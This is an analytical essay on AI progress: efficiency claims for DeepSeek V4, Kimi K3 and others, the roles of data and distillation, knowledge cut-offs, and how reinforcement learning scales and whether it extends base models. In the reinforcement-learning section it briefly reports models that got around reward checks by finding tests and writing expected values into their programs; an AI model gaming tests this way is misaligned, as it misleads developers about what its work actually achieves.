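When run with a context of a million tokens, V4-Pro needs 27% as much arithmetic per token as its predecessor, V3.2, and a stored record a tenth the size. In short conversations it probably needs more arithmetic than V3.2, since it has about a third more active parameters. DeepSeek began V4's pretraining on passages of about 4,000 tokens, where attention is a modest part of the work, and moved to longer ones in stages. The usual formula for estimating training compute ignores attention, so even a large saving there would hardly change the estimates. Sparse attention matters more in later stages of training, when a model may have to work through very long tasks many times.

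V3.2 already used a simpler form of sparse attention, without the compression. Developers normally can't change how a network relates tokens to one another once pretraining has started, but sparse attention is a partial exception. They can add it to a finished model by keeping the existing parameter tables and adding an indexer that selects which earlier tokens to compare. The old parameters keep their meaning, so further training only has to improve the indexer's selections and adjust the rest of the network to work with fewer tokens.

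DeepSeek's schedule for V4 shows that a network can switch from ordinary to sparse attention. V4-Flash trained with ordinary attention for its first trillion tokens. When the passages reached 64,000 tokens, the team briefly trained the indexer, then used sparse attention for the rest of the run. The switch came early in a run of 32 trillion tokens, so the network had plenty of time to adjust. The result is weaker evidence about a model that has already finished pretraining, like the one a developer would want to update.

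Sparse attention alone therefore does not necessarily require a new base model, but V4's other changes did. V4's networks have 284 billion and 1.6 trillion parameters, so neither could simply reuse V3.2's 671 billion. V4 also passes information between layers in a new way.

### Developers' claims for whole recipes

Developers more often report the gain from an entire recipe than from one change. Four recent claims look comparable at first, but they measure different things:

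| Model or recipe | Compared with | Claimed gain | What the figure measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | Kimi K2 | about 2.5× | Training efficiency across scales |
| Muse Spark | Llama 4 Maverick | more than 10× | Training compute for the same capability |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | DeepSeek-V3.2 | about 3.7× | Arithmetic per token with a million tokens of context |
| Magic's recipe | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 48× | Training compute for the same loss on private code |

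Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, of which 104 billion are active, and uses 16 of its 896 experts for each token. *Kimi K3* (2026) credits the 2.5× gain to new kinds of attention and of connections between layers, a new expert design, and "refined training and data recipes". Outsiders can isolate the effect of one of these changes, Attention Residuals, which let a layer draw directly on the outputs of much earlier layers instead of only on a running total. Jiufeng's *Attention Residuals* reports that Moonshot tested them at five model sizes and found a saving of about 1.25×. If that saving held at K3's size and didn't overlap with the gains from the other changes, it would account for about a quarter of the 2.5× on a logarithmic scale. The rest remains a combined effect of architecture, training methods and data.

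Efficiency was also only part of the difference between K3 and K2. *Kimi K2* (2025) reports that K2 had 32 billion active parameters and was trained on 15.5 trillion tokens. Training K3, a larger network, on the same number of tokens would have taken 3.25 times as much compute. Together with the better recipe, this would have increased effective compute eightfold. The additional FLOP would account for more than half of that increase on a log scale, and a larger training set would have raised compute's share.

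Meta obtained the figure for Muse Spark by training a series of small models, fitting a scaling law and comparing the compute needed to reach a given level of performance. This is the sensible way to compare recipes, but it assumes that the scaling law holds at full size. The figure also looks large because the baseline is Llama 4 Maverick, which had disappointed independent testers. Magic reads Meta's figures as a gain of only 3.3× over Kimi K2, which implies that K2 was already about three times as efficient as Maverick.

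DeepSeek's headline figure concerns running costs, but its tests of base models also provide evidence about training. V4-Flash has about a third as many active parameters as V3.2 (13 billion against 37 billion) and scored higher on 17 of 24 benchmarks. DeepSeek credits a combination of architecture, data quality and better training. More training tokens could also have made up for the smaller network.

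Magic makes the boldest claim, that it matched the base model of DeepSeek-V4-Pro with 48 times fewer FLOP, for about half a million dollars. V4-Pro has 49 billion active parameters and was trained on 33 trillion tokens, which implies about 10^25 FLOP, so Magic's run would have taken about 2 × 10^23. Magic then trained a model with about ten times as much compute as that run and reported a lower loss than any open base model it tested.

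Magic measured bits per byte, which removes differences between tokenizers, and tested on its own code and private code bought from other start-ups, which DeepSeek is unlikely to have seen. It deleted test documents that overlapped with its training data and had an outside firm, Fireworks, confirm the baseline results. But Magic chose the tests, and it is promoting its own recipe. It also wants to build the best model for programming and AI research, and says it gives less priority to subjects such as local news, sport and facts about notable people.

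The multiple therefore depends on the test. Against V4-Pro it is 21× on mathematics papers, 29× on physics papers, 120× on computer science papers and 127× on worked solutions to mathematical problems. Magic generated the worked solutions with Kimi K3, so a recipe with a lot of similar generated text in its training data would do especially well on them. The gain from a general improvement in algorithms should not vary sixfold between subjects, so some of the gain must come from matching the data to the test.

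Small differences in loss also correspond to large differences in compute. On the private code, V4-Flash scored 0.206 bits per byte and V4-Pro 0.202, and Magic's recipe needs more than twice as much compute to match V4-Pro as to match V4-Flash. If Magic had measured DeepSeek's model as 2% worse than it is, the 48× figure would be too high by about a factor of two. That would still leave a large gain of about 24×, and independent researchers could test the result if Magic published the model.

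Magic attributes its progress to "tens of changes" in architecture, optimiser, training objective and data selection, but does not say how much each contributed. Moonshot, Meta and DeepSeek also include data in their recipes. Gundlach and colleagues kept the training text fixed, so they did not test data. Because the experiments that isolate single changes leave out data and the claims about current models include it, neither can show how much of a recent gain came from the algorithms alone.

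Outsiders cannot make Magic's comparison for closed models, because the base models of Claude, Gemini and GPT are not available to test. Kaplan's compute disclosure suggests that Anthropic's recipe is efficient, but does not show whether its advantage comes from architecture, data or post-training.

### Lower loss and useful ability

Nearly all of these experiments measure loss on unseen text, and the small ones do so at losses far higher than those of useful models. Gundlach and colleagues compared components at a loss of 5.3, which means that the model typically gave the correct token a probability of 0.5%. The best Transformers in their experiments reached a loss of about 4, or a probability of roughly 2%. A model at that level can hardly write a sensible paragraph, so the experiments provide little evidence about reasoning or programming.

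In larger models, a small drop in loss may or may not improve answers. Under the scaling law Moonshot fitted in its tests of Attention Residuals, a 1.25× reduction in compute corresponds to a loss only about 1.3% lower. When Moonshot added Attention Residuals to a model with 48 billion parameters, the model's score on GPQA-Diamond, a test of advanced science questions, rose from 36.9 to 44.4, while its score on the broader MMLU test rose by only about one point.

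*Complex KDA* (2026) compares Moonshot's Kimi Delta Attention, which K3 uses in three-quarters of its attention layers, with a modified version called CKDA. The original had a slightly lower loss, but neither version was consistently ahead on benchmarks. Allowing for the margins of error, the two perform about equally at ordinary language modelling. A laboratory that selected designs by loss alone would have picked the original, even though its lower loss brought no clear gain in ability.

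DeepSeek's base models also show that a better recipe doesn't necessarily improve every result. V4-Pro has more parameters than V3.2, a newer architecture and more training data, and it scored higher on almost all of the 24 benchmarks. But on BigCodeBench, a test of practical programming, V4-Pro scored 59.2 and V4-Flash scored 56.8, both below V3.2's 63.9.

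## Experiments and observations on training data

Gundlach and colleagues left data out of their experiments, although developers change it in almost every release. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* groups better data and better algorithms as software progress, and calls the usual term, "algorithmic progress", something of a misnomer.

"New data" can mean four things. Developers can add more recent text, which should help a model answer questions about recent events and newly released software. They can filter text more strictly, so that the model learns more from each token. They can add synthetic text from another model, or have a model rewrite web pages more clearly, which should increase the supply of good text, particularly in mathematics and programming. They can also pay experts to write tasks, worked answers and marking schemes for post-training, which should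 improve the model at specific work such as drafting contracts.

### Stated and effective knowledge cut-offs

A model's stated cut-off usually marks when its developer stopped collecting text, but it doesn't show how much the model knows about the preceding months. In *Dated Data*, Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) defined a second date, the effective cut-off, as the date of the version of a source that the model predicts best. They collected monthly versions of about 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia articles from April 2016 to April 2023, measured models' perplexity on each month's versions, and took the month with the lowest perplexity as the effective cut-off.

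The RedPajama models had an effective cut-off of mid-2019, although their training data included a copy of Wikipedia from March 2023. This was because more than 80% of the Wikipedia text in the data was older than 2023. New web crawls still pick up many old copies of pages, and deduplication software misses copies that differ slightly. The Pythia models were trained on a collection with few web pages and three copies of Wikipedia from March 2020, and their effective cut-off matched that month. When the developers removed the extra copies, the effective cut-off moved earlier.

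This method requires the model's probabilities, which outsiders usually cannot get for closed models. Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025), in *LLMLagBench*, tested models with questions about the news instead. They had a DeepSeek model draft about 8,400 questions from news reports of 2021 to 2025, then checked these by hand and kept 1,713 whose answers were hard to predict, such as the date on which the actor Adan Canto died. Each answer received a score from 0 to 2, and an algorithm found the dates at which a model's scores dropped abruptly. For xAI's Grok 4, the first drop came in November 2024, the cut-off xAI had stated, although the model gave a date about a year earlier. For the open-weight gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI had stated July 2024, but the scores fell in September 2023, and the model gave September 2021.

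Some models had two drops. Claude Sonnet 4's average score fell from 1.25 to 0.93 in February 2023 and to almost zero in December 2024, a month before its stated cut-off. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that Anthropic pretrained the model on text up to early 2023 and then continued on a smaller amount of newer text. But at least eleven models from nine developers have a drop in the second half of February 2023. The developers are unlikely to have all stopped collecting data within a week or two of each other, so the cause is probably either something they share, such as the coverage of public web crawls, or a change in the questions. A double drop is therefore poor evidence of continued pretraining.

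Models can also know about events up to a few months after their stated cut-off, according to *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025). The wording of questions can affect estimates of a model's cut-off too. Vietnam redrew its administrative map in 2025, and *ViAdminShift* (2026) reports that 12 of 16 models gave only the old answer to at least 89% of questions about units that the reform had absorbed. Most of the models that knew about the reform gave the new answer only when the question mentioned the reform. Testing them with questions that don't mention it would therefore give too early a cut-off.

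The date given in a prompt can change a model's benchmark score. Meta's standard prompt for its Llama models gives December 2023 as the knowledge cut-off, followed by today's date. *The Date You Didn't Set* (2026) found that some values for today's date lowered these models' scores on a benchmark by 10 percentage points or more. In those cases, the models refused to answer or questioned the date in 11 to 52% of their responses. Models from four other developers with similar prompts showed no significant loss.

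### DeepSeek V3.1 as a data refresh

DeepSeek made V3.1, released in August 2025, by continuing to pretrain the original V3 base model on long documents, in passages of up to 32,000 tokens and then up to 128,000. V3 had gone through the same two phases, but for V3.1 the team collected more documents and extended the phases to 630 billion and 209 billion tokens, 10 and 3.3 times as many as before. The total, 839 billion tokens, is about a twentieth of what Moonshot used to pretrain Kimi K2 from scratch. With 37 billion active parameters, this training would have taken about 6 × 37 billion × 839 billion, or 1.9 × 10^23 FLOP, plus extra for attention over such long passages.

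DeepSeek then post-trained the new base and compared the result, without its reasoning mode, with the March 2025 version of V3:

| Benchmark | What it tests | V3 (March 2025) | V3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | Academic knowledge | 81.2 | 83.7 |
| GPQA-Diamond | Advanced science | 68.4 | 74.9 |
| AIME 2025 | Competition mathematics | 51.3 | 49.8 |
| LiveCodeBench | Short programming problems | 43.0 | 56.4 |
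| SWE-bench Verified | Repairing real software | 45.4 | 66.0 |
| Terminal-Bench | Working at a command line | 13.3 | 31.3 |

V3.1's largest gains are in agent tasks, and DeepSeek credits those to post-training. Knowledge barely changed. With reasoning enabled, V3.1 scored 84.8 on MMLU-Pro, against 85.0 for DeepSeek's earlier reasoning model, R1-0528.

V3.1's knowledge of the news also ended no later than its predecessor's, so continued pretraining doesn't necessarily bring a later cut-off. Pęzik and colleagues found that scores last dropped in July 2024 for both versions, and that both averaged 0.89 out of 2. They used the March version of V3 to mark all the answers, including its own, but its marks agreed closely with those of two people. DeepSeek had chosen the new documents for their length, and there is no sign that they were newer.

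No developer appears to have shown that fresher text alone raised a release's benchmark scores. Comparing Claude Fable 5.1 with Fable 5 comes close to a test, because Fable 5.1 has a training-data cut-off five months later and almost the same pretraining loss. Its AECI score is 4.7 points higher, but Anthropic did not report how much of that gain came from newer text and how much from further post-training.

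Researchers can look for the effect by splitting a benchmark at a model's cut-off. *Outrunning LLM Cutoffs* (2026) does this for Gemini 3 Pro, comparing how well it repairs crash bugs in an operating system's kernel that developers fixed before and after the end of January 2025. A model might do better on the older bugs because it has seen the fixes or knows the surrounding code, or because those bugs happen to be easier. The two sets are similar but not identical, since 38 of the 46 parts of the kernel with older bugs also had newer ones.

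A cleaner experiment would take two copies of one model, continue pretraining one on recent text and the other on the same amount of older text, and give both the same post-training. Outsiders now have suitable models for this experiment. On 30 November 2026, the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) released Olmicro, five models of 275 million to 2.7 billion parameters, with copies saved throughout training that researchers can continue training themselves. The experiments Ai2 released with them vary the architecture.

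### Better filtering and rewritten text

Ai2's larger Olmo models are useful for studying the effect of data quality because Ai2 publishes the training data and code as well as the weights. For OLMo 2, it saved a specialised mix of data for the last phase of pretraining, when the learning rate falls, and found that this improved results on many benchmarks. Olmo 3 matched Alibaba's Qwen3 32B after training on about a sixth as many tokens, according to *Spend 80% of Your LLM Compute on Data, Not Training* (2026), an article on Hugging Face. The two developers also used different training recipes, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of data.

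The article cites two studies that come closer. FineWeb-Edu, a collection of web pages filtered for quality, let a model reach the same result with about an eighth of the tokens. BeyondWeb, a method for rewriting web text, made training 7.7 times as fast. For a model of fixed size, compute is proportional to the number of tokens, so both figures can be compared with efficiency gains from algorithms. Each is several times the gain from any single change to the Transformer that Gundlach and colleagues measured. But the article argues for spending more on data, so it naturally cites striking results, and the gains may not hold for models a thousand times as large.

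*Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) points out that Qwen3 performs far better than Llama 2 despite having almost the same architecture. To compare the effects of data and algorithms, it proposes training old and new recipes on old and new data with the same compute. Judging from experience, the author expected data to matter far more.

Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* tested combinations of training recipes and text collections. The team picked one published open recipe and one public collection for each year from 2019 to 2025. The recipes ran from GPT-2 to OLMo 2. The collections ran from OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted, to UltraFineWeb, filtered by a program trained to predict which text will improve a model. The team trained models at budgets from 10^17 to 10^19 FLOP, using the same tokenizer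 throughout and choosing the best model size for each budget. It compared their scores on OLMES, ten fairly easy tests made up mostly of multiple-choice questions, because loss would have favoured models whose training text resembled the test text.

At 10^19 FLOP, improvements in data from 2019 to 2025 produced a 12.0× gain and improvements in recipes a 3.7× gain. On a logarithmic scale, data account for about two-thirds of the total. The recipe gain is in line with the 2.9× and 6.8× that Gundlach's experiments and competition data gave for 2019 to 2023.

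The two figures make the split between data and recipe look more certain than it is. Multiplying them gives 44×, but when the team changed data and recipe together, efficiency grew 1.57-fold a year, or about 15× over the six years. The two gains must therefore overlap considerably when measured in compute, even though the team explained 88% of the variation in test scores by adding a data effect to a recipe effect.

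Results also depend on the choice of test. Models trained on the Pile, a 2020 collection that includes medical papers, court opinions and computer code, scored much lower than models trained on the older OpenWebText. The team thinks this is because the OLMES questions are in ordinary English prose, so training on papers and code helps little. A programming test might have reversed the ranking. Magic's results depended on the test too, with its advantage over DeepSeek varying sixfold between subjects.

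Scale is the bigger problem, because 10^19 FLOP is a ten-millionth of a run of 10^26. A 10^19 FLOP run might train 300 million parameters on 5.6 billion tokens. Even OpenWebText contains that much text, so the experiment mainly measures quality. A frontier developer needs tens of trillions of tokens. Strict filtering would leave too few, and the model would have to train on the same text dozens of times, which works worse in practice than using a larger, more mixed collection. A large network can also learn from mediocre text that would crowd out better material in a small one. Better recipes matter most for keeping very large runs stable and affordable, a benefit that an experiment on small models cannot detect. Both effects suggest the experiment overstates data's share at the frontier, though nobody has measured by how much.

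The team didn't test synthetic text. Most of its datasets are selected from the same web crawl, and better selection can improve them only up to a point. If rewriting can make mediocre pages useful, as the BeyondWeb result suggests, the supply of useful training text could last much longer.

### Synthetic answers and expert-made tasks

Synthetic data can greatly improve a model after pretraining. DeepSeek trained a small model on 800,000 examples written by its strongest model, and the small model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6% to 45.8%, according to the Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*. The network stayed the same, so the gain came from the examples and the modest extra training on them. But the small model was weak and had a stronger model to learn from, which a frontier developer doesn't have. Frontier developers can still generate data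 with their own earlier models, and OpenAI highlighted its synthetic pretraining data when it launched GPT-5.

Frontier developers can instead buy data from people. Scale AI and Surge AI, which hire experts to write questions and worked answers, each had revenue of about $1 billion in 2025, mostly from large AI companies. Developers also buy replicas of websites such as Amazon and Airbnb, in which agents can practise. Podcast host Dwarkesh Patel describes advertisements for specialists who turn old documents into polished Word files and for lawyers who write realistic securities filings, and he estimates that each skill takes at least hundreds of experts. This demand suggests that developers consider the data valuable, but they have not published experiments that show how much a given number of expert-made tasks improves a fixed model.

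### Patel's argument from catching up

Patel infers the importance of data from how quickly rivals catch up. In *The data black hole at the center of AI* (Dwarkesh Podcast, June 2026), he cites Epoch AI's finding that the best open-weight models have been only four months behind the best closed ones since January. Rivals can train on a public model's answers and so acquire the skills it learned from its data. The answers don't reveal training settings, tricks or small architectural refinements. Patel argues that if these drove most progress, catching up would take longer.

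His "data" category is broad enough to include successful attempts that a model produces during RL, which means much of the compute used for RL counts toward data. Anyone who classified RL as an algorithm would draw a different conclusion from the same facts.

The argument also assumes that methods stay secret, which is only partly true. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* notes that academics nearly reproduced AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's protein-structure model, within seven months of its release. Several companies built reasoning models within months of o1, sometimes with several times less compute. DeepSeek and Moonshot publish much of their architecture. Epoch still doubts that borrowed ideas could make up for a tenfold difference in compute.

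The four-month figure depends on the models and tests chosen. Epoch AI found that Chinese models have been an average of seven months behind American ones since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14. The Hindustan Times' *China is having another AI moment* reported that Håvard Tveit Ihle of the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment found a lag of four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten on tests whose questions are secret. He thinks Chinese developers may be training their models to do well on the public benchmarks, perhaps unintentionally. If so, that would support Patel's view that data raise scores quickly, but some of the catching up would be in scores more than in ability.

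ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, estimates that Chinese developers are 6 to 7 months behind and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow American models. The second figure comes mainly from a calculation by the Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington. American developers have about 16 times as much compute, which on past trends should give them a lead of about 13 months. The institute estimates that distillation shortens this lead by about 6.5 months. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* compares this to having four times as many chips, which is consistent because fourfold is half of sixteenfold on a logarithmic scale. The estimate treats compute as the main cause of the lead and distillation as a substitute for compute.

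Distillation is only one of the channels in ChinaTalk's estimate. Chinese companies can also buy older datasets and RL environments at a fraction of the original price, adopt efficiency methods that American companies have already proved, read research posts, hear gossip and steal secrets. Patel's account fits the cheaper datasets but not the borrowed methods. If following American models is worth about seven months and distillation alone is worth 6.5, all the other channels together are worth only two weeks. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, told the US Senate that several other factors matter at least as much as distillation (Toner (2026)), which suggests that the institute's figure for distillation is too high or its total too low. The institute had little evidence for calibrating the distillation figure, chiefly DeepSeek's own distillation experiments.

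People who train models disagree about how much a model gains from distillation, or training on another model's answers. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* says that most distillation is fairly harmless, using one model to process and refine existing data, but that targeted distillation can bring large gains in a particular area. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) argues that distilled examples mainly give a model a starting point for RL, and that the big gains then come from RL on the model's own attempts. Its author works at Zyphra, which distils from other models, and so has direct experience but also an interest in the question. DeepSeek showed with R1 that RL could produce a reasoning model from a base model without distilled examples, though less efficiently.

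Chinese developers appear to have copied American models most in programming, where their own models also seem closest to American ones. Anthropic disclosed in February 2026 that three Chinese companies had collected answers from Claude in about 16 million exchanges. MiniMax accounted for about 13 million of them, in a campaign that focused on programming by agents. This pattern fits Patel's argument, but RL without any copying should also make the fastest progress in programming, because programs are easy to check automatically.

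A better test may be under way, because Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning and block suspected copying. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that these measures have cut the data harvested by 90 to 99%. If copied data keep rivals close, the gap should widen over the next few releases. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* reported in November 2026 that the gap might grow to nine months. But the US government was also tightening the rules on renting American chips to Chinese companies, and Zhipu, which makes the GLM models, has reportedly delayed releases for lack of chips. A wider gap in 2027 could therefore result from less copied data or less compute.

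## Experiments on reinforcement learning and reasoning

A developer with no stronger model to copy from can still train a model on its own attempts. RL works best on tasks that a computer can check, such as a mathematics problem with a known answer or a program that must pass a set of tests. Sholto Douglas, who worked on RL at Anthropic, told Patel in 2025 that no similar check exists for a great essay. He also described models that got around the checks by finding the tests and writing the expected values directly into their programs.

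### One step of training

*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan et al., 2025) describes a typical training step. The model makes 16 attempts at each of 48 mathematics problems, 768 in total. Each attempt can contain up to 12,288 tokens of reasoning and 2,048 of solution. A program scores each attempt 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if not.

The software then subtracts the problem's average score from each attempt's score. If 4 of the 16 attempts succeed, the average is 0.25, so each success gets +0.75 and each failure −0.25. The algorithm adjusts the parameters to make the tokens in the successful attempts more likely and those in the failed ones less likely, in proportion to these differences. The adjusted model makes the next set of attempts. If all 16 attempts fail, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. The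 same happens if all 16 succeed, so Khatri and colleagues stop using problems that the model solves at least 90% of the time.

Generating the attempts usually takes most of the chip time in RL. One step can require 768 × 14,336, or about 11 million, tokens. The network must run again for every new token because each depends on the ones before it, whereas in pretraining the text already exists and the chips can process all the tokens of a passage at once. Generating a token takes only about two operations per parameter, compared with six for learning from it. But the chips must fetch the parameters from memory each time, which leaves much of their arithmetic capacity idle. RL's share of training compute is therefore larger in chip-hours than in FLOP.

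### How scores rise with RL compute

In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1 together with R1-Zero, which it had made by applying RL directly to the V3 base model. According to Khatri and colleagues, the RL for R1-Zero took 100,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia H800s, or 3.75% of the compute used to pretrain V3. Developers increased RL compute quickly because it started so low, with a more than tenfold rise between OpenAI's o1 and o3.

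Khatri and colleagues, most of whom worked at Meta, used more than 400,000 chip-hours to find out how a model's success rate grows with RL compute. They fitted an S-shaped curve:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (M/C)^B)

R is the share of attempts that succeed after RL compute C, and R₀ is the share before RL. A is the success rate the model would approach with unlimited RL, M is the compute needed for half of the possible gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. Suppose R₀ is 20%, A is 60%, M is 10,000 chip-hours and B is 1. The model would reach 40% after 10,000 chip-hours, 56% after 100,000 and just under 60% after a million. The first tenfold increase would add 16 points, and the second would add less than 4.

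The team fitted the curve to the first 50,000 hours of a run on a model with 8 billion parameters, and it correctly predicted the scores up to 100,000 hours. The ceiling depends on the recipe. In one early comparison, more precise arithmetic in the network's last layer raised it from 52% to 61%, while repeated runs of the final recipe differed by only about 2 points. The ceiling also depends on the starting model. Llama 4 Scout, a mixture of experts with 17 billion active parameters, overtook the 8-billion-parameter model using a sixth of the RL compute. These scores come from problems held out of the training collection, so they are a better measure of how well a model learns one kind of mathematics than of its general ability.

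### Reasoning better and reasoning for longer

A reasoning model can do better than its predecessor because RL has improved its reasoning, or because it writes a longer chain of thought. Ord argued in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* that most of the early gains came from longer chains of thought. He compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a reasoning model, with Claude 3.6 Sonnet, the model Anthropic probably derived it from. At equal length, 3.7 Sonnet did only slightly better on competition mathematics. The larger gain came from chains of thought about 30 times as long.

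The gains from RL and from longer chains of thought cannot simply be added together, because RL also taught the model to use a long chain well. They differ greatly in cost. By Ord's estimate, the first reasoning models cost about 1% more to train than their predecessors, but a chain 30 times as long makes each answer about 30 times as expensive.

In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord estimates how much RL compute would match the gains from giving a model more compute to think when it is used. OpenAI launched o1 with two charts of its scores on AIME, a mathematics competition. In one, 100 times as much thinking raised the score from about 20% to 80%. In the other, 100 times as much RL raised it from about 33% to 66%. The score rose about half as much for the same proportional increase in RL, so going from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times as much RL. OpenAI's chart for o3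 fits this estimate, with the score rising from about 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase in RL.

Ord's comparison of o3 and GPT-5 is weaker evidence because OpenAI has not published GPT-5's RL compute. GPT-5 matched o3's scores with about a third of the tokens, which is what the rule predicts for a tenfold increase in RL compute, but the tenfold figure is a guess.

Ord also notes that RL provides less than a ten-thousandth as much information per FLOP as pretraining. This helps explain why RL needs so much compute, but not why its returns diminish so fast. If RL were only less efficient by a constant factor, its curve would shift to the right on a logarithmic compute scale but would not flatten.

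Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts that the gains from RL come largely from longer outputs but considers the evidence for the 10,000-fold figure weak. The slopes come from a few points on charts whose original axes had no numbers, and better algorithms can change them. In experiments by Khatri and colleagues, the team's own recipe gained more than twice as much per tenfold increase in compute as GRPO, the method DeepSeek used. At twice the slope, Ord's improvement from 20% to 80% would take 100 times as much RL compute instead of 10,000, the same multiple as for inference compute. The experiments used far less compute than o1 or o3, so they don't establish the slope for frontier models.

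Longer thinking also becomes cheaper over time. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to solve roughly 27% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million to do the same. Its tokens cost more, so the total cost fell about threefold in eight months. Epoch AI estimates that the cost generally falls by a factor of very roughly 5 to 10 a year, though it warns that small models tend to look better on benchmarks than in other uses.

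### Grok 3 and Grok 4

Grok 4 was an early test of very large-scale RL. A chart in xAI's July 2025 launch video showed little RL compute for Grok 3 and about as much RL as pretraining compute for Grok 4. Khatri and colleagues describe the increase as similar to the one from o1 to o3, which was more than tenfold.

If Grok 4 used Grok 3's base model, as Nesov thinks is probable, the two models would be a natural experiment on the effect of RL. By Ord's rule, a tenfold increase in RL should add about 15 points to a mid-range score, the same as letting the old model think about three times as long. Grok 4 did very well on benchmarks, but *AI in 2025* describes its abilities as the most uneven of any model. One would expect this if RL mainly improves performance on the kinds of task used in training.

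The chart is weak evidence of how much RL Grok 4 received. *AI in 2025* calls it unscientific and doubts that RL really took half of the compute. If xAI counted chip-hours, RL's share of FLOP would be lower, and Nesov gives a reason to expect a large difference. xAI did not yet have enough of Nvidia's rack-sized systems, so it had to generate RL attempts inefficiently, running a 3-trillion-parameter model on servers with too little linked memory.

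### Whether the base model sets a ceiling

If RL only makes a model more reliable at what its base model can already do, developers will eventually need a new base model to make further progress. To test whether RL does only this, researchers give the base model and its RL-trained version many attempts at each problem and compare their pass@k, the share of problems solved at least once in k attempts. Pass@1 measures reliability, and pass@k with a large k measures the range of problems a model can solve at all.

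Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models of 7 to 32 billion parameters before and after RL on mathematics, programming and visual problems. The RL-trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the original models overtook them after tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva set of science problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more problems than its RL-trained version at 128 attempts.

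For example, suppose a base model solves problem A in 10% of attempts and problem B in 2%, and that after RL it solves A in 90% of attempts and never solves B. Its average success rate with one attempt rises from 6% to 45%. But with 128 attempts, the base model is almost certain to solve A and has a 92% chance of solving B, while the RL-trained model solves only A.

Lucky guesses could have inflated the base models' scores, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. In an easy set of mathematics problems, the base model rarely solved 25, but it produced at least one valid chain of thought for 24 of them. They also tried six RL algorithms, with similar results. By contrast, a model with 7 billion parameters distilled from DeepSeek-R1's answers beat its base however many attempts the two were given, because the examples came from a stronger model.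 Yue and colleagues left open whether models trained with much longer RL would eventually overtake their base models.

*Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) defines a model's boundary as the problems it can solve at least once with unlimited attempts. A model that gives every token some probability would eventually solve every problem by chance, so the test cannot establish an absolute limit. In practice, the result depends on how many attempts researchers can run.

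The main reply was ProRL, which trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for about 16,000 chip-hours and reported strategies that the starting model lacked. *What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026) later examined 20 published RL models, including a successor to ProRL, all trained from models that could already reason at length. It gave every model eight attempts at each problem and divided the change in single-attempt scores into three parts: finishing within the token limit, being right more often once finished, and solving problems that the starting model had finished eight times and always got wrong.

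The last part added at most 2.1 percentage points on any of the four test sets. Yang checked 144 physics problems that only the RL-trained model had solved, and just five held up after more attempts and a closer reading. All of the physics gain in ProRL's successor came from finishing before it ran out of tokens. For the four models whose starting models often ran out of tokens, finishing explained nearly all of the average physics gain of about 8 points. For the other 16, greater reliability explained most of an average gain of about 3 points.

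Letting models reason for longer could replace much of their RL training. Yang selected physics and mathematics problems on which RL had helped under a limit of 4,000 tokens. Under that limit, the RL-trained models scored 68% on these problems and the starting models scored 44%, but the starting models reached 80% when they could write up to 64,000 tokens. The starting models had already learned long reasoning, often by distillation, so the results apply less well to RL on a model that has only been pretrained.

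RL can extend the range of problems a model can solve when its starting point is weak. *AuXSpec* (2026) trained a 27-billion-parameter model to write precise, testable descriptions of what a program should do. With 256 attempts, the model solved 96.3% of the problems after RL and 85.7% before it. The RL-trained model solved 33 problems that the starting model did not, and missed one that the starting model solved. The gap was still narrowing as attempts increased, but the starting model scored lower with 256 attempts than the RL-trained model did with eight.

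By contrast, a run on Alibaba's Qwen3-14B in *What Broke & Why* (2026) showed the same pattern that Yue and colleagues found. Single-attempt success rose by 2.1 points, while success within 64 attempts fell from 66.7% to 63.3%. That run lasted only 200 steps, while the longest run by Khatri and colleagues lasted more than 7,000.

*There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) argues mathematically for a ceiling. It treats a model as a mixture of strategies and RL as giving more weight to the successful ones. Once the strategies are specialised, any change that raises the average single-attempt score must lower the success rate on some problem. But the proof assumes that RL only reweights strategies the model already has, so it cannot show whether RL creates new ones.

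The results may differ because a model learns from a problem only if some of its attempts succeed. Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, tested this with three small language models on artificial tasks that required them to combine simple skills. Some versions had mastered every skill separately but gained nothing from RL, because they never produced a complete solution. With a modest number of worked examples of the combinations, RL brought large gains. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) instead proposes ordering the training problems so that the model has some successes to learn from.

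A developer can improve an old base model further by adding supervised examples or continued pretraining before the next round of RL. Cursor's Composer 2 is an example of how far RL on an existing base can go in one field. The practical limit comes when this costs more than getting a better base.

### Giving the same RL to weaker and stronger bases

Pachocki and Kaplan disagree over what RL contributes, and testing this requires applying the same RL to base models with different losses. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) did this with chess in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*. They pretrained networks of 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games, taught them to write out possible continuations before choosing a move, and then trained them with RL on chess puzzles, rewarding a network only if every move in its solution was correct.

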